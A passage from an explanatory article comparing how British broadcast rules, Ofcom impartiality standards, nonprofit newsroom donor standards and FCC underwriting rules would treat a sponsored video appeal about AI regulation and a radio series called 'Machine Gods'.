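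The 90-second appeal therefore couldn't run as an advertisement on British television, and an AI company couldn't buy time to argue for lighter regulation either. The rest of the video would have to meet the impartiality rules that Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, applies to political controversies and current public policy. A programme or a linked series would have to give opposing views a fair hearing, but "due" impartiality doesn't require equal time, much as Mr Justice Burton decided about *An Inconvenient Truth* in schools. Ofcom also forbids sponsorship of television news and current affairs. These rules don't apply to the same video on YouTube.

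A newsroom's ethics code would restrict the arrangement differently. AJI, the institute that publishes the Washington news site NOTUS, follows the Institute for Nonprofit News standards. Under those standards, it could take $20,000 from the nonprofit for reporting on AI agents, but it couldn't let the nonprofit approve the script or require a call for a ban. It would also have to name the nonprofit publicly, because newsrooms must disclose everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year.

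| Rules | Do they apply to the YouTube video? | What they would require |
|---|---|---|
| American endorsement guides | Probably not, because it promotes a cause | A clear disclosure, if it promoted a product |
| British ban on political advertising | No, only to television and radio | Removing the appeal |
| Ofcom's impartiality rules | No, only to licensed broadcasters and the BBC | A fair hearing for opponents of a ban |
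| Institute for Nonprofit News standards | Only if the creator adopts them | Editorial control and a named donor |

NPR's stations can start broadcasting *Machine Gods* in January 2027. The radio version has to meet the standards of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. Public stations may thank a sponsor on air, but they may not urge listeners to buy its product. A station would therefore have to cut a line telling the audience to sign up for a security service, which the hosts can include on YouTube.
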